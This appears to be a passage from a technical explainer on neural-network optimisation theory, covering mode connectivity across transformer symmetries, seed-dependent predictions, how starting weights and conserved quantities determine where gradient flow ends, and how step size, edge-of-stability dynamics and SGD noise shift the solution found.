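Permutations are a small part of a transformer's symmetries. The matrices inside the attention heads have others, and so does the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position to which every layer adds its output. RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, divides this list by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. We can therefore rotate the whole stream, and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's output.

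Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, first align two networks by comparing their weights, using permutations and a rotation. They then refine the alignment by gradient descent on the loss of networks near the midpoint between the two. Every permitted adjustment is an exact symmetry, so the two networks' functions don't change. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, train adjustments to both networks instead of one, and include the matrices inside the attention heads. The table below gives barriers in units of cross-entropy, and its rows use different data.

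| Networks | Source | No alignment | Aligned by comparing weights | Alignment trained on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2-style language model | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Large vision transformer, ImageNet | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia language model, 14 million weights | Li and Shen | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
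| Pythia, 160 million | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | Li and Shen | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

For the billion-weight model, the barrier of 4.60 before alignment means the typical probability of the correct next token falls to about a hundredth of what it is at the ends of the line. After alignment, it falls by only about a fifth. When Theus and colleagues allowed only permutations in the residual stream, the barriers were 0.45 for the vision transformer and 1.58 for the language model, so the rotation accounts for much of the improvement.

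Some of the remaining barrier may come from the search for a good alignment. Li and Shen prove that adjusting both networks gives no more freedom than adjusting one, yet it lowered the barrier for Pythia with 160 million weights from 0.27 to 0.18 because it made a good alignment easier to find. The barrier stayed low for Pythia with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo, another open language model, with 7 billion, so size alone doesn't guarantee a low barrier. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of optimisation also matter.

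### Connected networks that compute different functions

Two networks can compute different functions even when the barrier between them is low. The three-weight model abx + c gives an example. Its solutions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) compute f(x) = x and f(x) = 1. On the straight line between them, a stays at 1 while b falls by as much as c rises, so ab + c is always 1. The barrier is therefore zero without any alignment, but the prediction at x = 2 changes gradually from 2 to 1. Between two points on the hyperbola, by contrast, the barrier can be enormous even though both points compute the same function.

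The same thing happens in real networks. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a trained 164-layer ResNet with those of a second network farther along the low-loss path. The test error began to fall once the second network was about a tenth of the way along. From four tenths onwards, the pair did as well as the average of the two separately trained endpoints. Averaging identical functions can't reduce the error, so the path did not consist merely of rescaled or permuted versions of one network.

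Whether it matters which optimum training finds therefore depends on how the optima differ. Optima that differ only by a symmetry make the same predictions, though the choice between them may affect further training.

Other solutions compute different functions that agree on every input anyone has tested. If every test input to the three-weight model is also x = 1, testing cannot distinguish its two solutions. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) describes a corresponding situation, which arises because real inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Neighbouring pixels in photographs, for example, are strongly correlated, so a unit with no access to one pixel may be able to recover its brightness from the others. Two units with quite different weights can therefore give nearly the same output on every ordinary photograph.

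This also explains why separately trained networks don't always line up without permuting, even when researchers try to eliminate permutation symmetry. They do this by fixing some of each unit's weights at different constants, so that no two units are interchangeable. Bürgin and colleagues argue that the units may remain interchangeable on the inputs that actually occur. Training can still favour one arrangement, because it tends to favour small weights and one unit may need much larger weights than another to compute the same function.

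Networks that agree on all the test data can then give different outputs for an input that breaks the usual correlations, as they do at x = 2 in the small model. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied considerably more on some kinds of artificially corrupted images. Accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of which classifiers would do well on the corrupted ones.

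### Disagreement at equal accuracy

Two networks with equal test accuracy can give different answers on the test data, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different examples. Draxler and colleagues compared the test images that their ResNets and DenseNets (a related design) misclassified, and found an overlap of at most 70 per cent between any two networks. Their 56-layer ResNets misclassified 6.9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, or 690 out of 10,000. If two of these ResNets share 70 per cent of their errors, each misclassifies 207 images that the other gets right, so they disagree on at least 414 images.

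Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks trained from different random starts differed more in their predictions than networks sampled around one solution from a single training run, even when the sampled networks were far apart in weight space. This is one reason why a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of networks trained from different starts, often beats its individual members.

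The choice of optimum can also affect test accuracy. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately low learning rate to train 9-layer ResNets to more than 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training images. The networks' test accuracy ranged from 58.6 to 85.0 per cent, depending on the initialisation scale.

### Language models trained from different seeds

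Pretraining a language model repeatedly is expensive, so there are fewer experiments of this kind. The largest public set of runs comes from *PolyPythias* (2025), which adds 45 training runs to the Pythia models for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Performance on standard tasks, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

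Models with similar task scores can still make different predictions, as the image classifiers show. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Early in training the models quickly became more alike, then they diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again later, while the smallest never did. The models agreed more on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry more of the content, so an average over all tokens can hide much of the disagreement.

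Some of the differences between models trained from different seeds are present before training begins. *SeedPrints* (2026) reports that a language model's random starting weights make it favour certain tokens, and that this bias remains detectable after training, so a statistical test can link a trained model to its initialisation. The remaining bias may still be too small to affect the quality of the model's answers.

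## How the starting weights decide where gradient flow ends

Gradient flow is deterministic, so for given data its endpoint depends only on the starting weights. In a few models we can write the endpoint as an explicit function of these weights. The simplest is linear regression with more weights than training examples.

### Linear regression

A linear model predicts w · x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Let the rows of a matrix X be the training inputs and let y be the vector of targets. The loss is ½|Xw − y|², and gradient flow moves the weights with velocity

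dw/dτ = −Xᵀ(Xw − y),

where τ is training time. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The weights can therefore move only in directions that the inputs span, and the part of the starting weights w₀ that is perpendicular to every training input never changes.

This is enough to find the endpoint. The total movement must have the form Xᵀc for some vector c. If no training input is a combination of the others, the errors r = Xw − y follow dr/dτ = −XXᵀr and shrink exponentially to zero. At the end X(w₀ + Xᵀc) = y, which gives c = (XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀). The flow therefore ends at

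w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀), with X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

In a linear model, gradient flow ends at the zero-loss point closest to the starting weights. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that GD and SGD reach the same point if they converge to zero loss, because each of their steps is also a weighted sum of training inputs. If the weights start at zero, this point is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding a penalty on the squared weights and letting its strength shrink to zero selects the same solution.

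With a single training input x = (1, 2) and target 2, the zero-loss set is the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. Gradient flow from (0, 0) ends at (0.4, 0.8). From (1, 0) it ends at (1.2, 0.4), and 2w₁ − w₂ equals 2 at both the start and the end.

If we draw both starting weights from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, the endpoint is (0.4, 0.8) + z(2, −1)/√5, where z is Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation. Every run predicts 4 for the input (2, 4), but the predictions for (1, 0) have a standard deviation of about 0.89s, which further training doesn't reduce. The distribution of endpoints is also the exact Bayesian posterior for noiseless data if the prior is the distribution of starting weights.

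### A conserved quantity in the two-weight model

In the two-weight model, gradient flow follows

da/dτ = −rb, db/dτ = −ra, with r = ab − 1.

Both a² and b² then change at the rate −2rab, so their difference D = a² − b² stays constant. D is conserved for any training data, because changing the data changes only the common factor r, whereas the conserved combination 2w₁ − w₂ in the regression example depended on the training input.

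The start (2, 0.1) has D = 3.99. On the hyperbola b = 1/a, so the endpoint satisfies a² − 1/a² = 3.99. The positive solution for a² is about 4.23, so the flow ends at about a = 2.06, b = 0.49. The nearest zero-loss point is about (2.09, 0.48), so the flow does not end exactly at the nearest solution, as it does in linear regression. Das and colleagues prove that a² + b² at the endpoint equals √(D² + 4). On the hyperbola this is also the sharpness, which is about 4.46 here, compared with 2 at the balanced solution.

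For the general case, substitute a = exp(t) and b = exp(−t):

D = 2 sinh(2t), or t = ½ arcsinh(D/2).

The same formula gives t on the negative branch. The sign of a + b determines the branch, because a + b changes at the rate −r(a + b) and so cannot cross zero. If a + b starts at exactly zero, gradient flow converges to the saddle at the origin, but a random draw almost never produces such a start.

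This map turns any distribution of starting weights into a distribution of solutions. If p is the probability density of D at the start, the density of t at the end is

p(2 sinh 2t) × 4 cosh 2t.

This distribution is centred on t = 0 because a and b are symmetric, and its width depends on the initialisation scale. For independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation s, half of all starts have |D| below about 0.73s². Half of the runs therefore end within 0.002 of t = 0 when s = 0.1, within 0.18 when s = 1, and within 0.95 when s = 3. These figures are for gradient flow, since finite steps conserve D only approximately.

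### Conserved quantities in larger networks

The conservation of D follows from the rescaling symmetry, and the same argument works for any ReLU unit. Let w be the unit's incoming weights, including its bias, and a its outgoing weights. Changing them to cw and a/c leaves the loss the same, so the slope of the loss in that direction is zero:

w · ∂L/∂w = a · ∂L/∂a.

Under gradient flow, |w|² changes at the rate −2w · ∂L/∂w and |a|² at the rate −2a · ∂L/∂a. These rates are equal, so |w|² − |a|² stays constant. A network has one such conserved quantity for each hidden ReLU unit.

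Linear layers have more symmetry, and gradient flow conserves a whole matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, which is W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ for the first two. *Noether* (2021) traces the first proof to Arora and colleagues' 2018 work on fully linear networks. The value and output matrices of an attention head also affect the loss only through their product, so gradient flow conserves a matrix of this kind for them too. For a head with 128 internal dimensions, this matrix has 8,256 independent entries, about half as many as the 16,384 dimensions of the head's symmetry family.

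*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that the known conservation laws are complete for shallow ReLU and linear networks, meaning that no other independent quantity stays constant for every dataset. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends the analysis to convolutional layers, single attention layers and residual blocks, and shows that adding a shortcut connection to a block doesn't change its conservation laws.

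These laws determine less of the endpoint in a larger network than in the two-weight model. The 4,203-weight network from the equation count has 300 hidden units, so it has 300 conserved quantities if the units are ReLUs. These quantities fix the solution's position along the 300 rescaling directions, but moving along those directions doesn't change the function. The zero-loss set has 3,603 further dimensions, along which the endpoint depends on the path that the data and starting weights together determine. The conserved quantities can still influence that path by changing how quickly different parts of the network learn.

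### Large and small starts

The two-weight model shows this influence on speed. The product p = ab follows an equation of its own:

dp/dτ = −(p − 1)√(D² + 4p²).

The starting weights affect how p changes only through D and the initial product. If D is large, the square root hardly changes, so p approaches 1 at a steady exponential rate. If D is close to zero, learning is slow while p is small and speeds up as p grows. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) studies when conserved quantities make it possible to describe the training of larger networks in a similar way, using a few combinations of the weights instead of the full set.

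Gradient flow from (10, 0) ends at about (10.0005, 0.1), while gradient flow from (0.1, 0) ends at about (1.0025, 0.9975). At x = 1, the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights is (b, a). This gradient barely changes in the first run, going from (0, 10) to about (0.1, 10). In the second run, it changes in both length and direction, going from (0, 0.1) to about (1, 1).

In the lazy regime, these output gradients barely change during training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) introduced the term for a model that behaves like its linear approximation around its starting weights. Training then amounts to linear regression with the output gradients as features, so the endpoint formula above applies. In the rich regime, the gradients change substantially, and the network learns its features from the data. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), the matrix of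 dot products between output gradients for pairs of inputs, measures this change. In the two-weight model at x = 1, the NTK is the single number a² + b², which goes from 100 to 100.02 in the first run and from 0.01 to 2 in the second.

Both runs learn f(x) = x, so in this model the regime affects only the weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyse a network in which it also affects the function. They replace each weight of a linear regression by wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and start every uᵢ and vᵢ at the same value α, so the initial predictions are all zero. Each wᵢ is the two-weight model in different coordinates, since setting u = (a + b)/2 and v = (a − b)/2 gives u² − v² = ab. Gradient flow conserves uᵢvᵢ = α², and as a result

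dwᵢ/dτ = −4√(wᵢ² + 4α⁴) × (slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ).

For large α, the square root is nearly the same for every weight, so training behaves like ordinary linear regression, only faster. For small α, the speed of each weight is roughly proportional to its size. A weight that becomes larger than the others early on therefore grows even faster, and it may fit the data before the others have moved far from zero.

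For the single training input x = (1, 2) with target 2, gradient flow ends at wᵢ = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ), where ν is the value that makes the output match the target. Solving for ν gives the following solutions.

| α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.3 | 0.253 | 0.873 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

Large starts select (0.4, 0.8), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Small starts approach (0, 1), which has the smallest sum of absolute values and is sparse, meaning that some of its weights are zero. Woodworth and colleagues prove that for any dataset and any α, if the flow reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution that minimises the sum of q(wᵢ/α²), where

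q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

This function is close to z²/4 for small z and grows like |z| log|z| for large z, so it moves gradually from one preference to the other.

Suppose the true relationship uses only k of d inputs. Training from small starting weights then requires on the order of k log d examples to generalise well, while training from large ones requires on the order of d, even though both fit the training data perfectly.

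Reaching the sparse limit can require extremely small starting weights. If the training input were (1, 1.1), w₁ would shrink only in proportion to about α^0.18, so making w₁ ten times smaller would require making α more than 300,000 times smaller. Small starting weights are also close to the saddle at zero, where training is slow. Woodworth and colleagues find that models with higher powers, such as u³ − v³, which correspond to deeper networks, reach the sparse limit at much larger α.

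The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter, except in the sparse limit. If u₁ and v₁ start at 2α while u₂ and v₂ start at α, large starts lead to (1, 0.5) instead of (0.4, 0.8), but small starts still lead to (0, 1). In this model, random variation in the starting weights therefore spreads the solutions out in the lazy regime but has almost no effect when the weights start very small.

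Width can make a network lazy without large individual weights. Woodworth and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network of width k to fill in a 10 × 10 matrix from 60 of its entries, with initial weights of standard deviation α. The true matrix had rank one, so every row was a multiple of the same row. Training approximately recovered the missing entries when α²k was well below 1, but left them close to their initial values when α²k was well above 1, much as linear regression leaves the perpendicular part of w₀ unchanged.

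Similar effects appear in nonlinear networks. With 10,000 ReLU units and a single input variable, a small initial scale produced functions that joined the data points with straight lines, regardless of how the scale was divided between the two layers. A large initial scale produced smoother curves that depended on this division. On handwritten digits, a network with 5,000 hidden units had a test error of about 1.4 per cent when α, here a multiple of the standard initialisation, was at most 2, and about 2.4 per cent when α was 50 or more. All these networks classified the training data perfectly. Training only the output layer, with the hidden units left at their random initial weights, gave an error of 2.7 per cent, so training the hidden layer helped little when the initial scale was large. In all these test-error experiments, the standard initialisation was close to the edge of the lazy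 regime.

### Classification and the maximum margin

When a network classifies all its training data correctly, the cross-entropy loss has no minimum at finite weights, so gradient flow has no endpoint. The weights grow without limit, but we can still ask in which direction they grow.

Suppose a linear classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of w · x, and some w classifies every training example correctly. The margin of such a w is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that under gradient descent w/|w| converges to the direction with the largest margin. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), this holds for any starting weights and any sufficiently small step size. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*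 (2022) notes that when the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples, infinitely many directions classify the training data correctly, and some of them generalise badly.

The gradient is a sum over the training examples, each weighted by the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class. These probabilities fall exponentially as the weights grow, so the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the sum and determine the direction in which the weights grow. The starting weights contribute a fixed amount to a weight vector that keeps growing, so their share of it goes to zero.

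That share goes to zero slowly. Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2), in the first class. The part of w perpendicular to x keeps its starting value, as in linear regression, while the part along x grows like the logarithm of training time. If w₀ is perpendicular to x and has length 1, the angle between w and x is about 15 degrees at time 1,000 and still 8 degrees at time 1,000,000. Meanwhile, the loss falls from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Soudry and colleagues describe the convergence of the direction as logarithmic in the convergence of the loss, and suggest that this is why continued training can help after the training error reaches zero. A training run of realistic length may therefore end while the starting weights still have a visible effect.

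The two-weight classifier from the discussion of cross-entropy behaves the same way. D is conserved, but a² + b² grows without limit, so D has less and less effect on the direction of the weights, and the ratio a/b approaches 1. If training starts at (a, b) = (2, 0.1), the ratio is about 4.2 when ab = 1, 1.5 when ab = 5 and 1.2 when ab = 10.

### Deep nonlinear networks

The conservation laws hold exactly for ReLU units at any depth, but the results that identify an endpoint or a direction cover much simpler models. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) note that rigorous analysis is generally limited to settings such as matrix factorisation, shallow or linear networks, and gradient flow or full-batch gradient descent.

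Even linear networks can be difficult to analyse when their weights form full matrices. The sparse limit of the u² − v² model suggests that gradient flow from small initial weights should find the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values and the matrix counterpart of the sum of absolute values. Zhao reports that this conjecture is false in general, and that gradient flow sometimes finds a matrix of even lower rank. Zhao also stresses that many such theorems assume that training reaches zero loss.

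*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* reports that the maximum-margin result extends to fully connected deep linear networks with exponential loss. For nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues cite work by Lyu and Li on margins in homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without biases, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. But finding the largest margin, which is a convex problem for a linear classifier, is generally not convex for a deep network. It can then have several locally best solutions, so the direction that training approaches may depend on the starting weights.

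Rudoler and colleagues propose measuring the preference instead of deriving it. They look for a penalty whose gradient accounts for the difference between the actual weight updates and the gradient of the loss, or for the gradient that remains when training stops. The method recovered known penalties in simple models, and they also used it in deep networks to estimate the effect of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. It is less suited to measuring the effects of initialisation, because gradient flow follows the loss gradient exactly and that gradient is zero at a zero-loss endpoint. Both quantities are therefore zero, even in linear regression, where gradient flow from zero weights reaches the zero-loss solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

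For deep networks, the evidence on initialisation therefore comes mainly from experiments that vary the starting weights. In the 9-layer ResNets that Das and colleagues trained with a low learning rate, larger starting weights led to larger final weights, as the conservation of D would suggest. The networks' test accuracy varied widely with the initialisation scale, and was highest at the smallest scale and lowest at the largest. Das and colleagues state that their calculation for linear networks is not a theorem about these ResNets and doesn't predict their test accuracy.

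## How step size and minibatch noise move the endpoint: GD and SGD compared

Gradient flow leaves D = a² − b² unchanged in the two-weight model, so the starting weights alone determine where on the hyperbola it ends. The finite steps of GD and the random batches of SGD can change D and so lead to a different endpoint from the same start.

### One finite step

For a target y, the error is r = ab − y, and a step of GD multiplies a + b by 1 − ηr and a − b by 1 + ηr. Since D is the product of a + b and a − b, its new value is

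D′ = D(1 − η²r²).

The formula is exact. When η|r| is below √2, each step shrinks |D| and brings the two weights closer to equal size. The effect disappears in the gradient-flow limit, because halving η doubles the number of steps but divides the change per step by four.

In the earlier run from a = 2, b = 1 with η = 0.1, the first error is 1 and D falls from 3 to 2.97. The second error is 0.52, which lowers D to about 2.962. As the errors go to zero, D settles at about 2.958. This decrease in D is why the run ended slightly closer to t = 0 than gradient flow would have.

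### Label noise

Now suppose that every step uses the target 1 + ε, where ε is a fresh random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The formula holds for any target, but r = ab − 1 − ε no longer goes to zero, so D keeps shrinking after the weights reach the hyperbola.

With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the label noise alone multiplies D by about 1 − 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.9975 per step, so D halves about every 277 steps. The noise also makes the product ab fluctuate, which adds to the squared error and shortens the half-life to about 250 steps near the balanced solution. In the long run, the only endpoint left on each branch of the hyperbola is the one where a = b.

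This nearly removes the dependence on the starting weights. For starting weights with standard deviation 1, gradient flow brings half of all runs within 0.18 of t = 0, but after ten halvings of D, half lie within about 0.0002 of it. The starting weights still determine the branch, because a + b can't change sign unless ηr exceeds 1, which would take an error above 10 here. The product ab, and with it the prediction, keeps fluctuating around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.17 unless the learning rate falls.

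SGD can produce the same noise from a fixed dataset. Suppose the training set has two examples with x = 1 and targets 0.5 and 1.5. No weights fit both, and the average loss is lowest on the hyperbola ab = 1. GD uses the average target, 1, so its error relative to that target goes to zero and D stops changing. SGD with a batch size of one uses a target of 0.5 or 1.5 at each step, which amounts to label noise with σ = 0.5. D therefore keeps shrinking, and SGD ends at a different point from GD even though both minimise the same loss.

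Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a continuous-time version of this result for any loss that depends on two weights only through their product. The decay rate of |D| is proportional to the learning rate and to the variance across examples of the loss's slope with respect to ab, and inversely proportional to the batch size. In the example above, averaging B independently drawn targets at each step would divide σ² by B, making the half-life about B times as long without changing where the decay ends.

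The result extends to the individual units of a ReLU network, except that noise drives each unit towards a point where its incoming and outgoing weights have equally noisy gradients, which need not be where the weights are equal in size. In an experiment with a two-layer ReLU network, Ziyin and colleagues found that the two layers' weights became approximately equal in size, but the noise terms balanced much more closely.

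The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. Label noise changes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, which pushes the weights directly across the valley. Independent random noise added to a and b also pushes the weights along the valley. Ziyin and colleagues found that with independent noise in the same model, D wandered ever farther from zero instead of shrinking. How SGD distributes its time over solutions in the long run depends on the structure of the noise, so it is a separate question.

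### The largest stable step

The step size also limits which solutions GD can reach. One step changes the error to

r′ = r[1 − η(a² + b²) + η²rab].

Close to the hyperbola, r is small and the last term is negligible. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − ηS, where S = a² + b² is the sharpness. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the error changes sign and grows at every step. GD can therefore settle only where S is at most 2/η, except from rare initialisations that lead it exactly onto a solution.

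On the hyperbola, S = 2 cosh(2t), so the limit on S also limits t. With η = 0.1, GD can settle only where |t| is below about 1.50, and with η = 0.5 only where |t| is below about 0.66. With η above 1, GD can't settle on any of the solutions.

Gradient flow from (2, 0.1) ends at t ≈ 0.72, where the sharpness is about 4.5. GD with η = 0.5 can't settle there because the sharpness exceeds its stability limit of 2/η = 4. Its first five losses are 0.32, 0.35, 0.42, 0.07 and 0.03. The loss rises at first because the steps overshoot the valley, but the large errors also shrink D from 3.99 to about 2.07. GD ends at about a = 1.57, b = 0.64, where t ≈ 0.45 and the sharpness is about 2.9.

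The final sharpness is well below 4 because D stops shrinking once the error dies out, and nothing then pushes the sharpness back up. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that factorisation models often end well below the limit, whereas neural networks tend to end just below it.

### The edge of stability

In neural networks, sharpness tends to keep rising as long as training is stable. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, call this progressive sharpening. They trained networks with full-batch GD and measured the sharpness throughout. When it passed 2/η, the weights began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, and eventually the loss jumped. On a quadratic loss the swings would have grown forever, but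 in these networks the sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 2/η. The loss went up and down over short periods but fell over long ones.

This regime, called the edge of stability, appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks trained on images, and in a transformer trained on text. For standard image classifiers, avoiding it would require impractically small steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, GD would need η below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, it finished training in 329 steps.

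Another of their experiments shows that the step size limited the sharpness. They trained a network with η = 2/200 until its sharpness hovered around 200, then cut η to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. However, very wide networks sharpen less, and with cross-entropy the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers.

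The reason GD doesn't diverge lies in how the sharpness varies along the valley. At a distance x from the valley floor, the loss is higher by about ½Sx². It is therefore lower where S is smaller, and the gradient has a small component that pushes the weights towards such places. If u is the direction of greatest curvature, then

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w).

The term xSu averages out because it changes sign as the weights swing from one side to the other, while ½x²∇S keeps the same sign, so it accumulates and lowers the sharpness. In the two-weight model, this second term shrinks D by a fraction 2ηr²/S per step. At S = 2/η, this fraction is η²r², which agrees with the exact formula.

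Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, use this expansion to predict the average path without following each swing. The average path descends the loss plus a penalty on sharpness, and the average squared size of the swings determines the penalty's strength. Only one strength keeps the sharpness at 2/η, so they can solve for it. This gives a smooth curve called the central flow, which is gradient flow with the part that would raise the sharpness removed. When several curvatures reach 2/η together, a similar calculation finds the penalty that keeps them all there.

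They tested the prediction on a range of networks. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. After that, GD moved far from the gradient-flow path but stayed close to the central flow. The derivation is informal, so the evidence for the prediction is this numerical agreement. The derivation also assumes progressive sharpening rather than explaining it. Theoretical work continues, for instance in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

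SGD has no equally simple rule for sharpness. In the 2021 experiments, its sharpness didn't always settle, though larger steps and smaller batches generally led to lower values. A different measure of curvature may follow a simple rule instead. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations* (2026) cites work by Andreyev and Beneventano in which the curvature of each batch's own loss, measured along that batch's gradient, approaches 2/η.

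### Modified losses

When training is stable, another approach is to find a loss whose gradient flow passes close to the points that GD visits. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by about −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, where H is the Hessian, because the gradient changes along the way. GD moves them by −η∇L only. To match GD, the flow therefore needs an extra velocity of −½ηH∇L, which is the negative gradient of (η/4)|∇L|². Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, conclude that GD approximately follows gradient flow on the modified loss

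L + (η/4)|∇L|².

The additional term is zero at every zero-loss solution because the gradient is zero there, so it cannot rank these solutions, even though it looks like a penalty that favours flat ones. It changes only the path. In the two-weight model, the modified loss is L × (1 + ½η(a² + b²)), which is zero everywhere on the hyperbola. Away from the hyperbola, its gradient flow shrinks D by a fraction of about η²r² in each interval of length η, which agrees with the exact formula for small steps.

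Barrett and Dherin used the same model as an example and found that larger steps led to a flatter part of the hyperbola. They also trained networks to classify handwritten digits, and larger learning rates led to smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. To strengthen the effect beyond what a stable step size allows, they added the penalty to the loss explicitly, with a larger coefficient. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 by more than 12 per cent. The explicit penalty is also zero at every zero-loss solution, so it can change the endpoint only by changing the path training takes.

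Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a similar formula for SGD that uses every example once per pass through the data. Averaged over all orders of the m batches, SGD approximately follows gradient flow on

L + (η/4m) Σ|∇Lₖ|²,

where Lₖ is the loss on batch k. This penalty equals the one for GD plus a term that measures how much the batch gradients differ from their average. For small batches, its strength is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

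If the network fits every example perfectly, all the batch gradients are zero and the penalty again vanishes. If it can't, the penalty can move the minimum itself. In the example with targets 0.5 and 1.5, each batch gradient on the hyperbola has squared length 0.25(a² + b²), so the modified loss is lowest near the balanced solution. This agrees with D continuing to shrink under SGD.

The formula describes only the average of many runs and assumes that the learning rate multiplied by the number of batches is small. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation, since training sets usually contain many batches. In the central-flow experiments, the formula for GD was slightly more accurate than plain gradient flow while training was stable, but it failed at the edge of stability. For Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023)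 finds that the corresponding term involves the sum of the absolute slopes. Depending on the settings and the stage of training, the term can penalise this sum, but more typically it makes the sum harder to reduce.

### Drift along the zero-loss set

Modified losses describe how the weights approach the zero-loss set, but with label noise the weights keep moving after they arrive. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) study this movement for small learning rates η in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. SGD takes on the order of 1/η steps to get close to the set, then drifts along it over about 1/η² steps.

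The mechanism resembles the edge of stability, except that random noise, rather than instability, keeps the weights off the valley floor. The loss pulls them back to the floor within about 1/η steps, but nothing reverses their movement along the valley. A drift of order η² per step therefore adds up to a substantial distance over 1/η² steps. In the two-weight model, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the half-life of D from about 277 steps to about 27,700.

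For squared loss, label noise creates gradient noise whose covariance on the zero-loss set is σ² times the Hessian. Li and colleagues prove that in the limit of small η, the weights then follow a deterministic path along the set that reduces the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. In the two-weight model, the trace is a² + b², and their equation gives the same decay of D as the one-step formula. With several training examples, the trace and the sharpness can differ, so a lower trace doesn't always mean a lower sharpness.

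The drift can change the function that the network computes. Consider again the regression with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², the single input (1, 2) and the target 2. Gradient flow ends near (0.4, 0.8) from large balanced starts and near (0, 1) from small ones. On the zero-loss set, the trace is

4(u₁² + v₁²) + 16(u₂² + v₂²).

For given w₁ and w₂, the smallest possible trace is 4|w₁| + 16|w₂|. Among the weights that fit the data, this is lowest at (2, 0), where it equals 8, compared with 16 at (0, 1). Label noise therefore leads to (2, 0), which predicts 2 for the input (1, 0), whereas the gradient-flow solutions predict about 0.4 and 0.

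When the inputs all have a similar typical size, minimising the trace instead favours the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Li and colleagues prove that if the true relationship uses k of d such inputs, SGD with label noise can recover it from almost any start, using on the order of k log d examples. Gradient descent needs small starting weights to do as well. Label noise can undo the effect of a large initialisation in this model, given enough steps and a small enough learning rate.

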